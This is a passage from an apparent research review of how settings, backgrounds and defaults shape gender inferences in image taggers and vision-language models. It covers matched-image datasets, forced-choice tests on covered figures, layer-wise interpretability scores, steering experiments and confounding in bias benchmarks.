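The setting effect is about 0.58 and the appearance effect about 0.39. For this tagger and these two places, the background mattered more than the person's appearance, even though every portrait showed the face clearly from the front.

Part of the effect came from missing gendered tags. In the garage, Clarifai gave about 116 women mostly masculine tags and left another 174 neutral. The pattern was clearer in the two kitchens. When the portraits were moved from the home kitchen to the professional one, the number of women tagged correctly fell from about 189 to 57, but the number tagged as men rose only from about 50 to 55. The professional kitchen mostly removed feminine tags without adding masculine ones. A tagger returns a limited number of keywords, so tags about ovens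 and counters can displace tags about the person.

A tag can also describe the place, as "bride" reasonably does for a wedding dress shop even when the person in front of the dresses is a man. When Barlas and colleagues pasted one man into a photo of the shop, IBM's Watson returned tags for a women's cape and a women's scarf. A caption such as "a woman in a dress shop" would have been clearer evidence that the model had misclassified the man's gender.

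The results for the sports bar don't fit a simple stereotype. The crowdworkers rated the bar as masculine, but Clarifai gave female tags to almost twice as many people there as on a plain white background. Nearly all the people it tagged as female were women, so Clarifai's tags were more accurate with the bar as the background. Each kind of place had only one photograph, so the lighting or colours of that particular bar may explain the result.

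The other services responded differently. In the garage, Amazon tagged about 204 of the 290 men correctly. It tagged only about four women as men, but it gave no woman a feminine tag, whereas on plain white it had tagged about 267 women correctly. Watson used no gendered tags in five of the eight places, and Imagga tagged almost everyone as a man or as neutral, whatever the background.

These are keyword services from 2019, so their results are weak evidence about current VLMs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the background behind a person and asked a VLM for the person's gender. Marin-Llobet and colleagues come close with their matched kitchen and construction scenes, but they change the person instead of the background.

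*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested recent models on 23,176 composite pictures of birds, changing the background while keeping each bird's position and size the same. It measured how far the score for the class the model had first predicted, landbird or waterbird, exceeded the score for the other class. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

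Unlike the study by Barlas and colleagues, the bird study also replaced some backgrounds with others of the same type, as a control. In OpenAI's CLIP, changing between land and water shifted the score 1.67 times as much as a same-type change. The ratio was 1.56 in a version trained on LAION images and 1.39 in a related model, SigLIP. A same-type change therefore had 60% to 72% of the effect of a change between land and water. If the same is true of people, much of the difference between one dress shop and one garage could come from details of those two photographs that are unrelated to weddings or cars.

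### The same setting with a different person

Most recent sets of matched images keep the setting fixed and change the person, the reverse of the background experiment. This makes them suitable for studying how gender affects a model's other judgements.

Smith, Farinha and colleagues made such a set, GenSynth, in *Balancing the Picture* (2023), using COCO photographs that each show one person. They cropped out the area around the person, used an image-editing model to turn the person into a man or a woman, and pasted the edited crop back into the photograph. An automatic filter discarded poor edits, leaving 3,973 photographs with one male and one female version each, or 7,946 images.

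Smith and colleagues then searched these images with gender-neutral captions, such as one about a person skateboarding, and measured the imbalance among the top K results:

MaxSkew@K = max over g of ln(share of gender g in the top K / desired share of g).

CLIP's score at K = 25 was 0.26 on ordinary COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women, and 0.23 on the edited photographs in GenSynth. A random ranking scores about 0.14, because 25 results never split exactly in half. These scores mean that the more common gender made up roughly 16.2 of the 25 results with ordinary photographs, 15.7 with edited ones and 14.4 by chance.

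Smith and colleagues conclude that much of the gender bias measured on ordinary photographs comes from scenes and backgrounds. For CLIP, however, matching the backgrounds removed only about a quarter of the imbalance above chance, which supports a weaker conclusion. Even a quarter may overstate the effect of backgrounds. The male and female versions of a photograph share a background, so they tend to rank close together, which evens out the gender balance in the top 25 regardless of any gender bias in the model.

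A side experiment in the same study comes closer to testing the shortcut. Smith and colleagues pasted a random face of the intended gender onto each person and left the rest of the photograph alone. CLIP identified the intended gender only 67.9% of the time, compared with 93.6% for untouched photographs. If half of the new faces matched the person's original gender, and CLIP classified those as accurately as untouched photographs, then it identified the intended gender in only about 42% of the photographs where the two differed. In the rest, the hair, body, clothes and setting would have outweighed the new face. But badly blended or very small faces could produce the same result.

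Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, generated whole scenes with the image model Midjourney. Their PAIRS set has 200 images, four for each of 50 scenarios, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman in nearly the same surroundings. In 20 of the scenarios the person's job is unclear, and four VLMs were asked to choose between two options, such as doctor or nurse. All four chose the male-dominated job more often for men than for women. The models tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses.

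This is an effect of gender on the choice of job, with the setting fixed. Fraser and Kiritchenko mention the opposite inference, that a person who is cooking must be a woman, but their questions don't test it. The images could support part of such a test if someone asked for the person's gender instead, but they couldn't isolate the effect of the setting, because the hospital and restaurant images show different women.

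In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) used this approach at a much larger scale. They wrote captions that paired 260 occupations with different combinations of gender, race and physical characteristics, generated more than 5.4 million images with Stable Diffusion, and kept 170,832 of them in 13,824 matched sets. They then searched for each occupation without naming a gender or race, such as "a construction worker", and used MaxSkew to measure which versions ranked highest. All six dual-encoder models they tested favored some groups over others. Like GenSynth, this test measures how changing the person affects an image's match with a neutral description.

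In the most tightly controlled set, only the faces were edited. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues used a Gemini image model to make ten versions of each of 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. The versions covered five racial groups and two genders, for a total of 480 images. The researchers instructed the model to keep the background, clothing, pose and lighting the same.

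Chen and colleagues showed five VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated and which seemed safer to approach. They ran every comparison in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same person both times. The models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. The results for education varied, but GPT-5 and Gemini tended to pick men.

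The room and the clothes were the same in both versions, so these differences are good evidence that a face alone can change a current model's judgements about income, education and safety. But the study includes no questions about the person's gender and never changes the setting behind a given face, so it doesn't show whether a kitchen would make any of these models more likely to write "woman".

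### Unintended differences between matched images

Changing the person in a generated image can also change the background. Howard and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a picture of a doctor, where replacing "Hispanic female" with "Asian male" can also change the room. To limit this, they made the images in a set share, for part of the generation process, the internal maps that link words to image regions. Larger changes to the person needed less sharing, which let the backgrounds differ more, so they varied the amount of sharing at random across 100 attempts and filtered the results.

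Leakage remains a problem in newer sets. *GeoBiaset* (2026) tests whether the person in a photograph affects a model's guess about where it was taken, using 28 edited versions of each scene. The editing instructions were to keep the original lighting and background, but the paper warns that the background's appearance may vary between versions.

GenSynth is safer in this respect because it leaves the original photograph unchanged outside the box. Inside the box, the editing model can still redraw part of the kitchen or whatever the person is holding. The masking test from the dataset audits could check for this. If a classifier can still identify which version showed the woman with the person masked, the edit has changed the setting or the size or shape of the masked area.

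Fraser and Kiritchenko accept small background differences in PAIRS, arguing that it is also a problem if these differences increase a model's bias. This is reasonable for deciding whether a model is safe to use, but it doesn't help identify the cause of the bias. Random differences tend to average out over many scenarios, but if the image generator consistently gave men grander offices, the average would mix the effects of office and gender.

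Image generators have their own stereotypes. Smith and colleagues warn that an instruction to make someone more feminine can add pink clothes, and one to make someone more masculine can add a beard. Such exaggerated cues make the person easier to classify, which raises the appearance effect and makes the setting less likely to change the answer. Prompt wording can also affect the gender depicted. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), switching to a more descriptive prompt that still didn't specify gender changed the person's gender for 15 of 67 occupations, 13 of them from male to female.

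Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared how one model, Qwen2-VL, treats real and generated people by following its internal gender score from layer to layer, with ten pictures per condition. The curves for real and generated construction workers had a correlation of 0.90. For nurses the correlation was 0.64, which could be due to chance in a sample this small.

Real photographs avoid these problems, but one that happens to show a mismatch can differ from a typical photograph in many other ways. COCO-GB, the balanced captioning test described earlier, relies on unusual photographs, which may be harder to interpret because of distance, pose or clothing. Some mismatches are also hard to find. Hall and colleagues dropped occupations for which they couldn't find enough pictures. For example, they found fewer than five usable photographs of a female plumber with a male client. Their set therefore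 lacks some of the rarest pairings, where a shortcut should cause the most errors.

Filtering generated images biases the test towards people who are easy to classify. Howard and colleagues kept a set of images only if CLIP detected the intended gender or other characteristic in enough of them, then tested CLIP among other models. Smith and colleagues also used CLIP to check that each edited person resembled real people of the intended gender, and Abdollahi and colleagues required a detectable face. These filters remove failed images, but also images of the blurred, turned-away or partly hidden people for whom the setting matters most.

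## What models say and encode when the person's gender cannot be seen

Marin-Llobet and colleagues built a test set of only people whose gender can't be seen, a group most other test sets leave out. They generated pictures of faceless or covered figures at work with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a human annotator removed every picture with a visible sign of gender. They used 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations.

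### Neutral descriptions, male guesses

The researchers tested four open VLMs with seven or eight billion parameters each. One prompt asked the model to describe what the person was doing, and the other was a forced choice: "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when describing the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 never did in 900 descriptions each, and Qwen2-VL did so only for one waiter. LLaVA used gendered words in about a quarter of its descriptions, with male words in 21% and female words in 3%. It described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as men.

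The forced choice produced very different results. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each model answered "male", next to the share of women in the US workforce.

| Occupation | Women in workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
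| Delivery driver | 7.7% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4% | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66.0% | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Waiter | 69.8% | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Librarian | 84.9% | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86.4% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
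| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

On average, the models answered "male" 80% of the time, whereas matching the workforce in these occupations would have meant 42%. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four models answered "female" most of the time. The errors ran in one direction, since no occupation with a mostly male workforce got mostly "female" answers.

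Because the models always write the likelier word, these counts of answers may exaggerate their preference for "male". The question also puts "male" before "female", so a tendency to pick the first option would raise every number in the table.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the neutral descriptions hide a bias that the forced choice exposes, though LLaVA's answers about hairdressers complicate this. LLaVA called 27% of the hairdressers women and 8% men in its descriptions, but it answered "female" for only 3% under the forced choice. For at least 14 of the 60 pictures, then, it described a woman in one answer and guessed "male" in the other. The forced choice can therefore change the model's answer as well as expose a bias, and few real users ask for a one-word guess about someone they can't see.

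In the researchers' examples, Qwen2-VL still guessed male when told to list the visible cues before answering. For a construction worker, it listed the high-visibility jacket and the drill, then guessed male. For a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the job isn't specific to one gender, and again guessed male. The written reasons may not have produced the answer, but the model could evidently associate flower shops with women and still answer "male".

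### How a male default can hide the effect of the setting

All 240 answers about covered chefs were "male". This is only weak evidence that models don't infer a woman from cooking, because about a quarter of US chefs are women, crowdworkers in the study by Barlas and colleagues rated a professional kitchen as masculine, and the 15 occupations don't include a person cooking at home. Cleaners, hairdressers and babysitters are better evidence that a male default can outweigh a setting's female stereotype.

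The pictures still had a large effect on the answers. Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 88% of makeup artists, 67% of nurses and no chefs, although the annotator had found no sign of gender in any of them. In the odds calculation, the model seems to start with odds that strongly favor "male", and most workplaces are not associated with women strongly enough to reverse them. This makes a shortcut easy to miss. If a home kitchen lowers the probability of "male" from 99% to 80%, "female" becomes twenty times as likely, but the model still answers "male" every time.

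The study can't show how much of the difference between occupations comes from the setting, because it never places the same figure against different backgrounds. The nurse wears scrubs in a hospital and the firefighter wears protective gear at a fire, so clothing and setting change together. Pose and build may change too. If the image generator drew its "ambiguous" florists with broad shoulders, a model could reasonably label them "male" because of their build.

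That worry has some basis, because image generators also default to men. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports the share of men in images that models generated for different professions. The table compares those shares with how often, on average, the four models above guessed "male".

| Type of profession | Men in generated images | "Male" guesses about ambiguous figures |
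|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 93.0% | 95% |
| No strong stereotype, or mixed workforce | 68.3% | 92% |
| Mostly female | 22.5% | 65% |

Small gaps mean little because the professions and models differ, but the gap in the last row is hard to dismiss. For female-dominated jobs, the generators mostly followed the stereotype, whereas the four VLMs mostly guessed against it when the figure was covered.

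Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated the forced-choice test on real photographs of construction workers and nurses, and the answers closely matched those for the generated pictures. This makes it less likely that the generator alone caused the male guesses. But the test included only one female-dominated job, and the nurse photographs showed a mixture of nurses and doctors in scrubs. Asking people to guess the gender of the same figures could reveal cues that one annotator may have missed.

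The reason models default to male is unsettled. Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that the cause is simply more men in the training data, since models also default to male for occupations that the data don't show as mostly male. They point to people's similar tendency to assume that an unspecified person is a man.

Another possible explanation is that a covered figure may look more like the training photographs of men, because it lacks the long hair, makeup or dress that many women in photographs have. Captions could add to this, since Bhargava had the impression that annotators wrote "man" without visible evidence much more often than "woman". The explanation could hold even if most hairdressers in the data are women, as long as most of the hard-to-see ones are labeled "man".

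The effect would have to be strong, however. If the training photographs matched the US workforce, the odds that a hairdresser is a woman would be 11.5 to 1. "Male" would be the better guess only if feminine cues were missing more than 11.5 times as often among male hairdressers as among female ones. That seems unlikely for people photographed from behind or in heavy clothing, so either the photographs show a larger share of men among hairdressers than the workforce has, or the models give the missing cues too much weight.

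According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2022 that CLIP matched the word "person" more readily with white and male faces, and was more likely to mark race or gender explicitly for other faces. If current VLMs learned the same pattern, the wording of the forced-choice question might favor "male", because it asks about "this person".

Models don't always guess the default gender. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025), which tests what VLMs infer from everyday personal videos, includes an example in which the person filming never appears. The model guessed that this person was "female" with 60% confidence, citing a cartoon sculpture with a red scarf and a red envelope, and noted that it had no direct gender cues. The guess came from the setting alone, but one example can't show how often this happens.

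### Reading gendered words from image patches

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured what the models encode before they answer. Their Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS) relies on a method for translating image patches into words, which *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) introduced for VLMs in general.

Krojer and colleagues ran about three million captions through a VLM's language network and stored the words' vectors at several layers. To interpret an image patch, they looked up the stored words whose vectors were most similar to the patch's. For example, the vector for a patch showing a clock on a tower is close to that of the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

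LALS uses gendered words as the reference. Each word i has a value gᵢ, which is +1 for words such as "mother" and "actress" and −1 for words such as "father" and "actor". The score of patch t at layer ℓ is the average over its k nearest words,

LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ,

with k usually set to 20. If 14 of the 20 are female words and 6 are male, the score is +0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

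Those patches can be anywhere in the picture. If the strongest ones in a picture of a florist cover the flowers, a female score means the model associates the flowers with female words. It doesn't show that the model represents the florist as a woman.

To check that the score responds to people, the researchers made matching kitchen scenes containing nobody, a man, a woman, or both. The empty kitchen scored close to zero. Adding a man or a woman produced scores of the matching gender on and around that person, and when both were present, each person's score had the correct sign. Ten pictures without people had a mean score of +0.001. A kitchen therefore doesn't register as female by itself, but this test, like the one with the empty construction site, doesn't show how the setting affects the score of an unclear figure.

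Two further checks support the score. Shuffling the "male" and "female" labels of the reference words removed 98% of the signal, and changing k to 10 or 50 changed the difference between genders by less than 15%.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict gender from the patch vectors of 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible. It was 97% accurate at layer 4 and 94.5% at layer 16. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with LALS, so the two measures share only about a quarter of their variation. The correlation is statistically significant, and the reported p-value of 0.003 implies that the comparison used about 30 pictures. Modest agreement might be expected, because the probe was trained on faces and bodies that the ambiguous pictures don't show.

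A weakness of LALS is that it assigns every patch 20 gendered neighbors, even if the patch resembles none of them closely. Krojer and colleagues estimate that their method gives a meaningful description for 55% to 62% of patches in Qwen2-VL and an older LLaVA, as judged by another AI model. They did not study whether the descriptions predict what a VLM does. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that every LALS score depends on this one projection, and they haven't tested how much the results would change with a different one.

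### How the score changes from layer to layer

LALS follows three kinds of curve through the network. In one, seen for firefighters and construction workers, the score is male from the start and usually becomes more so. In another, seen for nurses and makeup artists, it rises to between +50% and +80% on a normalised scale about three quarters of the way through, then falls but stays female.

For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, scores level off on the female side in the middle layers, at +25% to +40%, then fall sharply towards the last layer, in some cases becoming male. The models' pooled guesses for these occupations are mostly "male", so what the middle layers encode differs from the models' answers. Cleaners are an exception, because their scores are male in the middle layers too, although most cleaners are women.

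Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as an asymmetric filter that suppresses female associations and lets male ones through. The curves would look similar if every score drifted towards male words, because male scores would grow while female ones shrank. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by following the scores for empty scenes to the last layer, where a drift would make them male and a filter would leave them near zero.

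Matching patches to words may also work better at some layers than at others. Krojer and colleagues found that patches in the early layers, and even at the input, most resemble word vectors from the middle layers. But that alone should make male scores fade along with female ones, and they don't.

A more basic difficulty is that a fall in the score at the last layer can't affect the model's answer. The model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, and at each layer that position takes information from the patches as the previous layer left them, so the last layer's patch outputs are never used. Any suppression that affects the answer must happen in an earlier layer or at the position that produces the answer, which LALS doesn't measure.

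The filter doesn't seem to come from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and answer carefully. The version of Qwen2-VL without this training had similar curves, but its female score fell less, so instruction tuning may have strengthened the pattern. The comparison covers only one model's internal scores, so it doesn't show whether the untuned version would also answer "male".

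The researchers then gave the tuned model occupation names without a picture. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female score grew in the late layers instead of falling. The researchers infer that the associations originate in the image encoder. The test shows that the network processes the word "florist" and a picture of a florist differently, but the fall occurs inside the language network, after the image encoder has finished, so the encoder can't be solely responsible for it.

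Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, found another late change in several VLMs, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They asked the models which gender is likely to do a job better and counted answers such as "both" or "equal" as fair. When they read an answer from each of the last ten layers, the share of fair answers peaked before the final layer and then dropped suddenly.

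Lan and colleagues also compared the probabilities of "male" and "female" underlying the answers. The 32-billion-parameter model gave fair answers to 75% of the gender questions in one set, but its average distance from an even split was 0.116, which corresponds to a split of roughly 74% to 26% if the distance uses natural logarithms. Fair answers, like the neutral descriptions of covered workers, can accompany uneven probabilities. The two cases are otherwise different, because these questions are about men and women in society and include an instruction not to treat the picture as strong evidence.

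### Changing the signal inside the model

A score can track something that has no effect on the answer. To test for this, Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the patch vectors in Qwen2-VL while it was processing a picture. They first subtracted the average vector of the male words from that of the female words and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a gender direction d. At layer 16, they removed this direction from every patch vector h:

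h ← h − (h · d) d.

The table gives the percentage of "female" answers for the occupations whose results they report, with 20 pictures of each.

| Occupation | Before | After removing the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 65% | 30% |
| Preschool teacher | 60% | 40% |
| Librarian | 50% | 40% |
| Pilot | 45% | 30% |
| Firefighter | 0% | 0% |

The change is seven pictures for nurses and only two for librarians. All the changes go in the expected direction, and the female LALS scores for nurses, preschool teachers, librarians and florists also fell by 60% to 90%.

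Removing d moved the answers towards "male" rather than towards an even split, even though it removes male and female signals along that direction alike. This suggests that the male default doesn't depend on the patches encoding "male" along d. The patches contain some evidence for "female", and without it the model defaults to "male". That default could come from the language network or from image features that d doesn't capture.

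In the reverse experiment, the researchers used pictures of visibly female and visibly male people to build a female direction, which they added to the patch vectors. They tested it on three occupations that had female scores but mostly male guesses, with 30 pictures of each. As they increased the strength, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% in Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA, it reached about 97% before stronger changes began to damage the output.

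Adding a random direction of the same size moved the answers by only a few percentage points, which rules out that any disturbance makes the models answer "female". The removal experiment has no such control. Adding the female direction at the same strength in the late layers had no effect, as one would expect if the models had already transferred the relevant information out of the patches by then. But vectors are several times longer in those layers, so the same addition changes them proportionally less.

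Together, the experiments show that a gender signal in the patches can change the answer, but not where that signal comes from in an ordinary picture. In a picture of a florist, for example, it could come from the person's clothes, their posture or the shop.

Clothing is the only cue the researchers isolated. In Qwen2-VL, changing a construction worker's hat to pink cut the male score by about half, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue scrubs. These changes were comparable to the differences between occupations. A pink wall could have the same effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

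Embeddings, the vectors that search and ranking systems use to compare pictures, may still associate a setting with women even when the model answers "male". In a small retrieval test using pictures of people whose gender was ambiguous, 70% to 80% of the nearest neighbors of florists and preschool teachers were pictures of women, compared with almost none for construction workers. But the pictures of women showed indoor service jobs and those of men showed physical work outdoors, so a florist may have matched the women only because both were indoors. The researchers call the result preliminary for this reason.

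### Which part of a model carries the association

If a picture of a kitchen and the word "kitchen" can both suggest a woman, it helps to know how much each contributes. *Images Speak Louder than Words* estimates this for GLIP, a model that finds objects in an image from a written list. It measures the other direction, from gender to objects, by adding up the gaps in false detections:

bias = Σ |false positive rate with men − false positive rate with women|,

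summed over 66 types of object in COCO. The total was 1.434, or about 2 percentage points per object.

On COCO, masking the people lowered the total bias by 32.6%, to 0.967, and replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it by 15.5%, to 1.212. On PASCAL-Sentence, a smaller collection, the reductions were 13.0% and 5.6%. Changing both image and text on COCO reduced the bias by less than the sum of the two separate reductions, so the two percentages are not shares of a whole.

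Part of each total is noise, because gaps in either direction add to it. When the researchers randomly split COCO pictures of men into two groups, the total was still 0.278, and the same test with pictures of women gave 0.359. Subtracting about 0.3 from the totals raises the effect of masking to roughly 40%. On PASCAL-Sentence, the random splits gave 0.341 and 0.381, each about half of the total of 0.763 there.

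Even after this correction, more than half of the COCO gap remained when the people were masked. GLIP still made different errors in pictures of men than in pictures of women when little more than the surroundings and an outline was visible. Differences between the settings probably explain much of the remaining gap.

The researchers used causal mediation analysis to locate the effect inside GLIP. This method separates the part of a change's effect that passes through one component from the part that bypasses it. They left the photograph unchanged but set the image encoder's attention heads, which combine information from different positions, to the values they would have had with the person masked. This alone produced about 53% of the reduction from masking the person in the photograph. Doing the same in the module that combines image and text produced about 56%. The two figures overlap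 because the encoder's output passes through that module.

So in GLIP, visible gender affects object detection mainly through the image. This finding can't show which part of a model would produce an inference from a kitchen to "woman", because there the clue is the room and the output is a gendered word. It is also weak evidence about the balance between image and text in general, because GLIP's text input is little more than a list of objects.

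*Worst of Both Worlds* looks at a model with fuller text. VL-BERT fills in a hidden word in a caption, such as the last word of "The man is drinking beer", with or without a picture. For an object E and a gender g, the association is

S(E, g) = ln [P(E | g) / P(E | neutral)],

where the neutral version replaces the gendered word with "person", or leaves out the picture when the test concerns images. Subtracting the male score from the female one gives the bias for that object.

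For purses, aprons, briefcases and beer, the word in the caption and the person in the picture pushed the prediction in the same stereotyped direction, so the biases compounded. For suits and wine, gender made little difference. Each object had only six pictures of men and six of women, so these results are illustrations more than estimates.

A larger test used captions alone and 40 objects that most of a small group of people had considered masculine or feminine. VL-BERT's associations mostly matched those stereotypes, though most of the objects were more strongly associated with men in VL-BERT than in BERT, a model trained only on text. The test measures how strongly "man" predicts an object word such as "apron". This shift therefore does not establish that the model assumes people are men by default.

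The compounding may carry over to a context shortcut, since a prompt that names the occupation can add to the effect of the picture, as in the pronoun test by Xiang and colleagues. Marin-Llobet and colleagues avoid this by leaving the occupation out of the question.

In CLIP, the association between gender and occupation depends heavily on a very small part of the image encoder. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose output resembled words for gender. They then replaced each head's output with its average over all pictures, so that it no longer carried information about any particular picture.

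The researchers selected four of CLIP's 384 attention heads, all near the end of the encoder, and replaced them. The share of female doctors that CLIP labeled "nurse" fell from 78.2% to 55.3%, and the share of male doctors fell from 39.4% to 36.7%. A single head in the last layer produced most of the improvement. Across all 42 occupations, the association between gender and prediction fell only slightly, from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1, but replacing four random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. Accuracy for nurses dropped by 5.4 percentage points, because CLIP had been getting some of them right by relying on gender.

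Heads like these would be a natural place to look for a context shortcut. If the one in the last layer also responds to a hospital or a kitchen when the person is covered, the setting is feeding the same signal as a face. Yasser and colleagues tested only how a visible person's gender affects the predicted job. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) edits similar internal features.

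The language network may matter more in VLMs that write text than it did in GLIP. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, a different team from the Zhao and Wang of 2017) asked models questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and then swapped the gender in the question. While a model processed the swapped question, they partly replaced one layer's activations with those from the original question. A larger change in the answer meant that the layer was more sensitive.

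Late language layers were usually the most sensitive. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the last one accounted for 65% of the total effect on one dataset and 28% on COCO. But the experiment changes a word in the question and not the photograph, so it favors the part of the model that processes words. The results for the image encoder are also puzzling, because in LLaVA-1.5 it never receives the question. Its activations should therefore be identical for both versions, and replacing them should have no effect, yet the study attributes about a third of the effect on the first dataset to the encoder.

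High sensitivity didn't reliably identify the layers that matter for reducing bias either. When the researchers weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time, the correlation between a layer's sensitivity and the change in their bias score was 0.33, which could easily be chance with only six layers. Weakening the layer with the second-highest sensitivity had almost no effect on the score.

The pattern also depended on the question's wording. In InstructBLIP, another VLM, the language layers dominated when the question named an occupation; otherwise the image layers did. A forced-choice question about "this person" doesn't name an occupation, so a model may rely more on the image to answer it than to answer a question about "the nurse".

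## How the setting distorts measurements of gender bias

Many benchmarks measure gender bias by asking a VLM the same questions about photographs of men and of women and treating any difference in the answers as bias. But the two groups appear in different settings, so part of the difference may come from the setting, a problem statisticians call confounding.

The share of "Yes" answers for men is

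P(Yes | man) = Σ P(Yes | man, b) · P(b | man),

summed over all settings b, and the formula for women has the same form. In an invented example, a model says that 60% of people on sports fields can work under pressure, but only 40% of people in kitchens, whatever their gender. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women are on sports fields and everyone else is in a kitchen, the model answers "Yes" for 54% of men and 48% of women. The benchmark then shows a gap of 6 percentage points for a model that ignores gender. Confounding can also hide a bias. If the same model favored women by 6 points in each setting, the benchmark would show no gap at all.

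Smith and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a search system that doesn't use images. It compares only the words of captions, after a program has replaced words like "man" and "woman" with neutral ones, so it can favor one gender only through words for things like activities and objects. On COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women, its MaxSkew score for gender imbalance in the top 25 results was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for CLIP and 0.14 for a random ranking. This doesn't prove that CLIP works the same way, but it means a MaxSkew of 0.24 is not, by itself, evidence that a model responds to gender.

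### Gender clues in four benchmarks

Hirota and colleagues looked for such clues in four datasets used to test for gender bias. COCO-gender comes from COCO, MIAP from OpenImages, and FACET and PHASE from other large collections. They followed the audit method of Meister and colleagues, training classifiers to predict gender from one isolated feature at a time, using equal numbers of men and women. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy; guessing would give 50%.

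| Collection | Objects | Background | Colour | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76.3% | 60.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| FACET | 70.6% | 62.1% | 57.0% | 49.9% |
| MIAP | 73.3% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 51.7% |
| PHASE | 81.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

Objects were the strongest clue in every collection, but some of them aren't part of the setting. The classifier received a list from an automatic object detector, and the study's example list includes a skirt, a shoe and a tennis racket, so some of the 71% to 81% comes from clothing. The colour classifier saw the whole photograph shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, so it could also use the person's skin and clothes.

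The background figures, from photographs with the person blacked out, are a better measure of the setting. They range from 58% to 66%, which is above chance (50%) but much lower than the figures for objects. The size of the blacked-out area may account for some of the difference from chance.

### Altering the photographs and measuring again

A clue distorts a benchmark only if the model's answers depend on it. To test whether they do, Hirota and colleagues altered one feature at a time, at three strengths. They shifted the hue or brightness by up to 10, 20 or 30 units on a scale of about 250, blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, or blurred everything except the person. Human viewers still gave the original gender label for at least 99.5% of the strongly altered photographs they checked.

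Six generative VLMs, each with seven or eight billion parameters, answered 81 questions about personality traits, skills and occupations. The questions came from Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, and the possible answers were "Yes", "No" and "Unsure". The measure of bias was

YGap = share of "Yes" for men − share of "Yes" for women.

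A positive value means more "Yes" answers for men. The researchers also tested five dual-encoder models, including three versions of CLIP, by using them to search gender-balanced sets of photographs with prompts such as "A photo of a doctor". They measured bias in the top 1,000 results with MaxSkew.

If M is either score on the original photographs and M′ is the score on the altered ones, the relative change is

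Δ = 100 × |M − M′| / |M|.

The table summarises Δ for the weakest alterations across 19 combinations of model and collection for the generative models and 20 for the dual-encoder models. The medians are calculated from the study's full results.

| Alteration | Generative: median | Generative: largest | Dual-encoder: median | Dual-encoder: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 3% | 23% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
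| Brightness | 2% | 6% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 10% of objects blacked out | 19% | 49% | 13% | 22% |
| Background blurred | 20% | 175% | 13% | 43% |

Blurring the background also changed individual answers. LLaVA-1.5 switched from "No" to "Yes" when asked whether one person could become a salesperson. Only one photograph appeared in SigLIP's top ten results for "A photo of an unkind person" both before and after a weak blur.

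Hirota and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks measure responses to these other features rather than gender bias itself. They support this by showing that Δ tends to be larger for features that predict gender better, with a correlation of 0.31 for the generative models and 0.54 for the dual-encoder models. These correlations correspond to about 10% and 29% of the variation in Δ.

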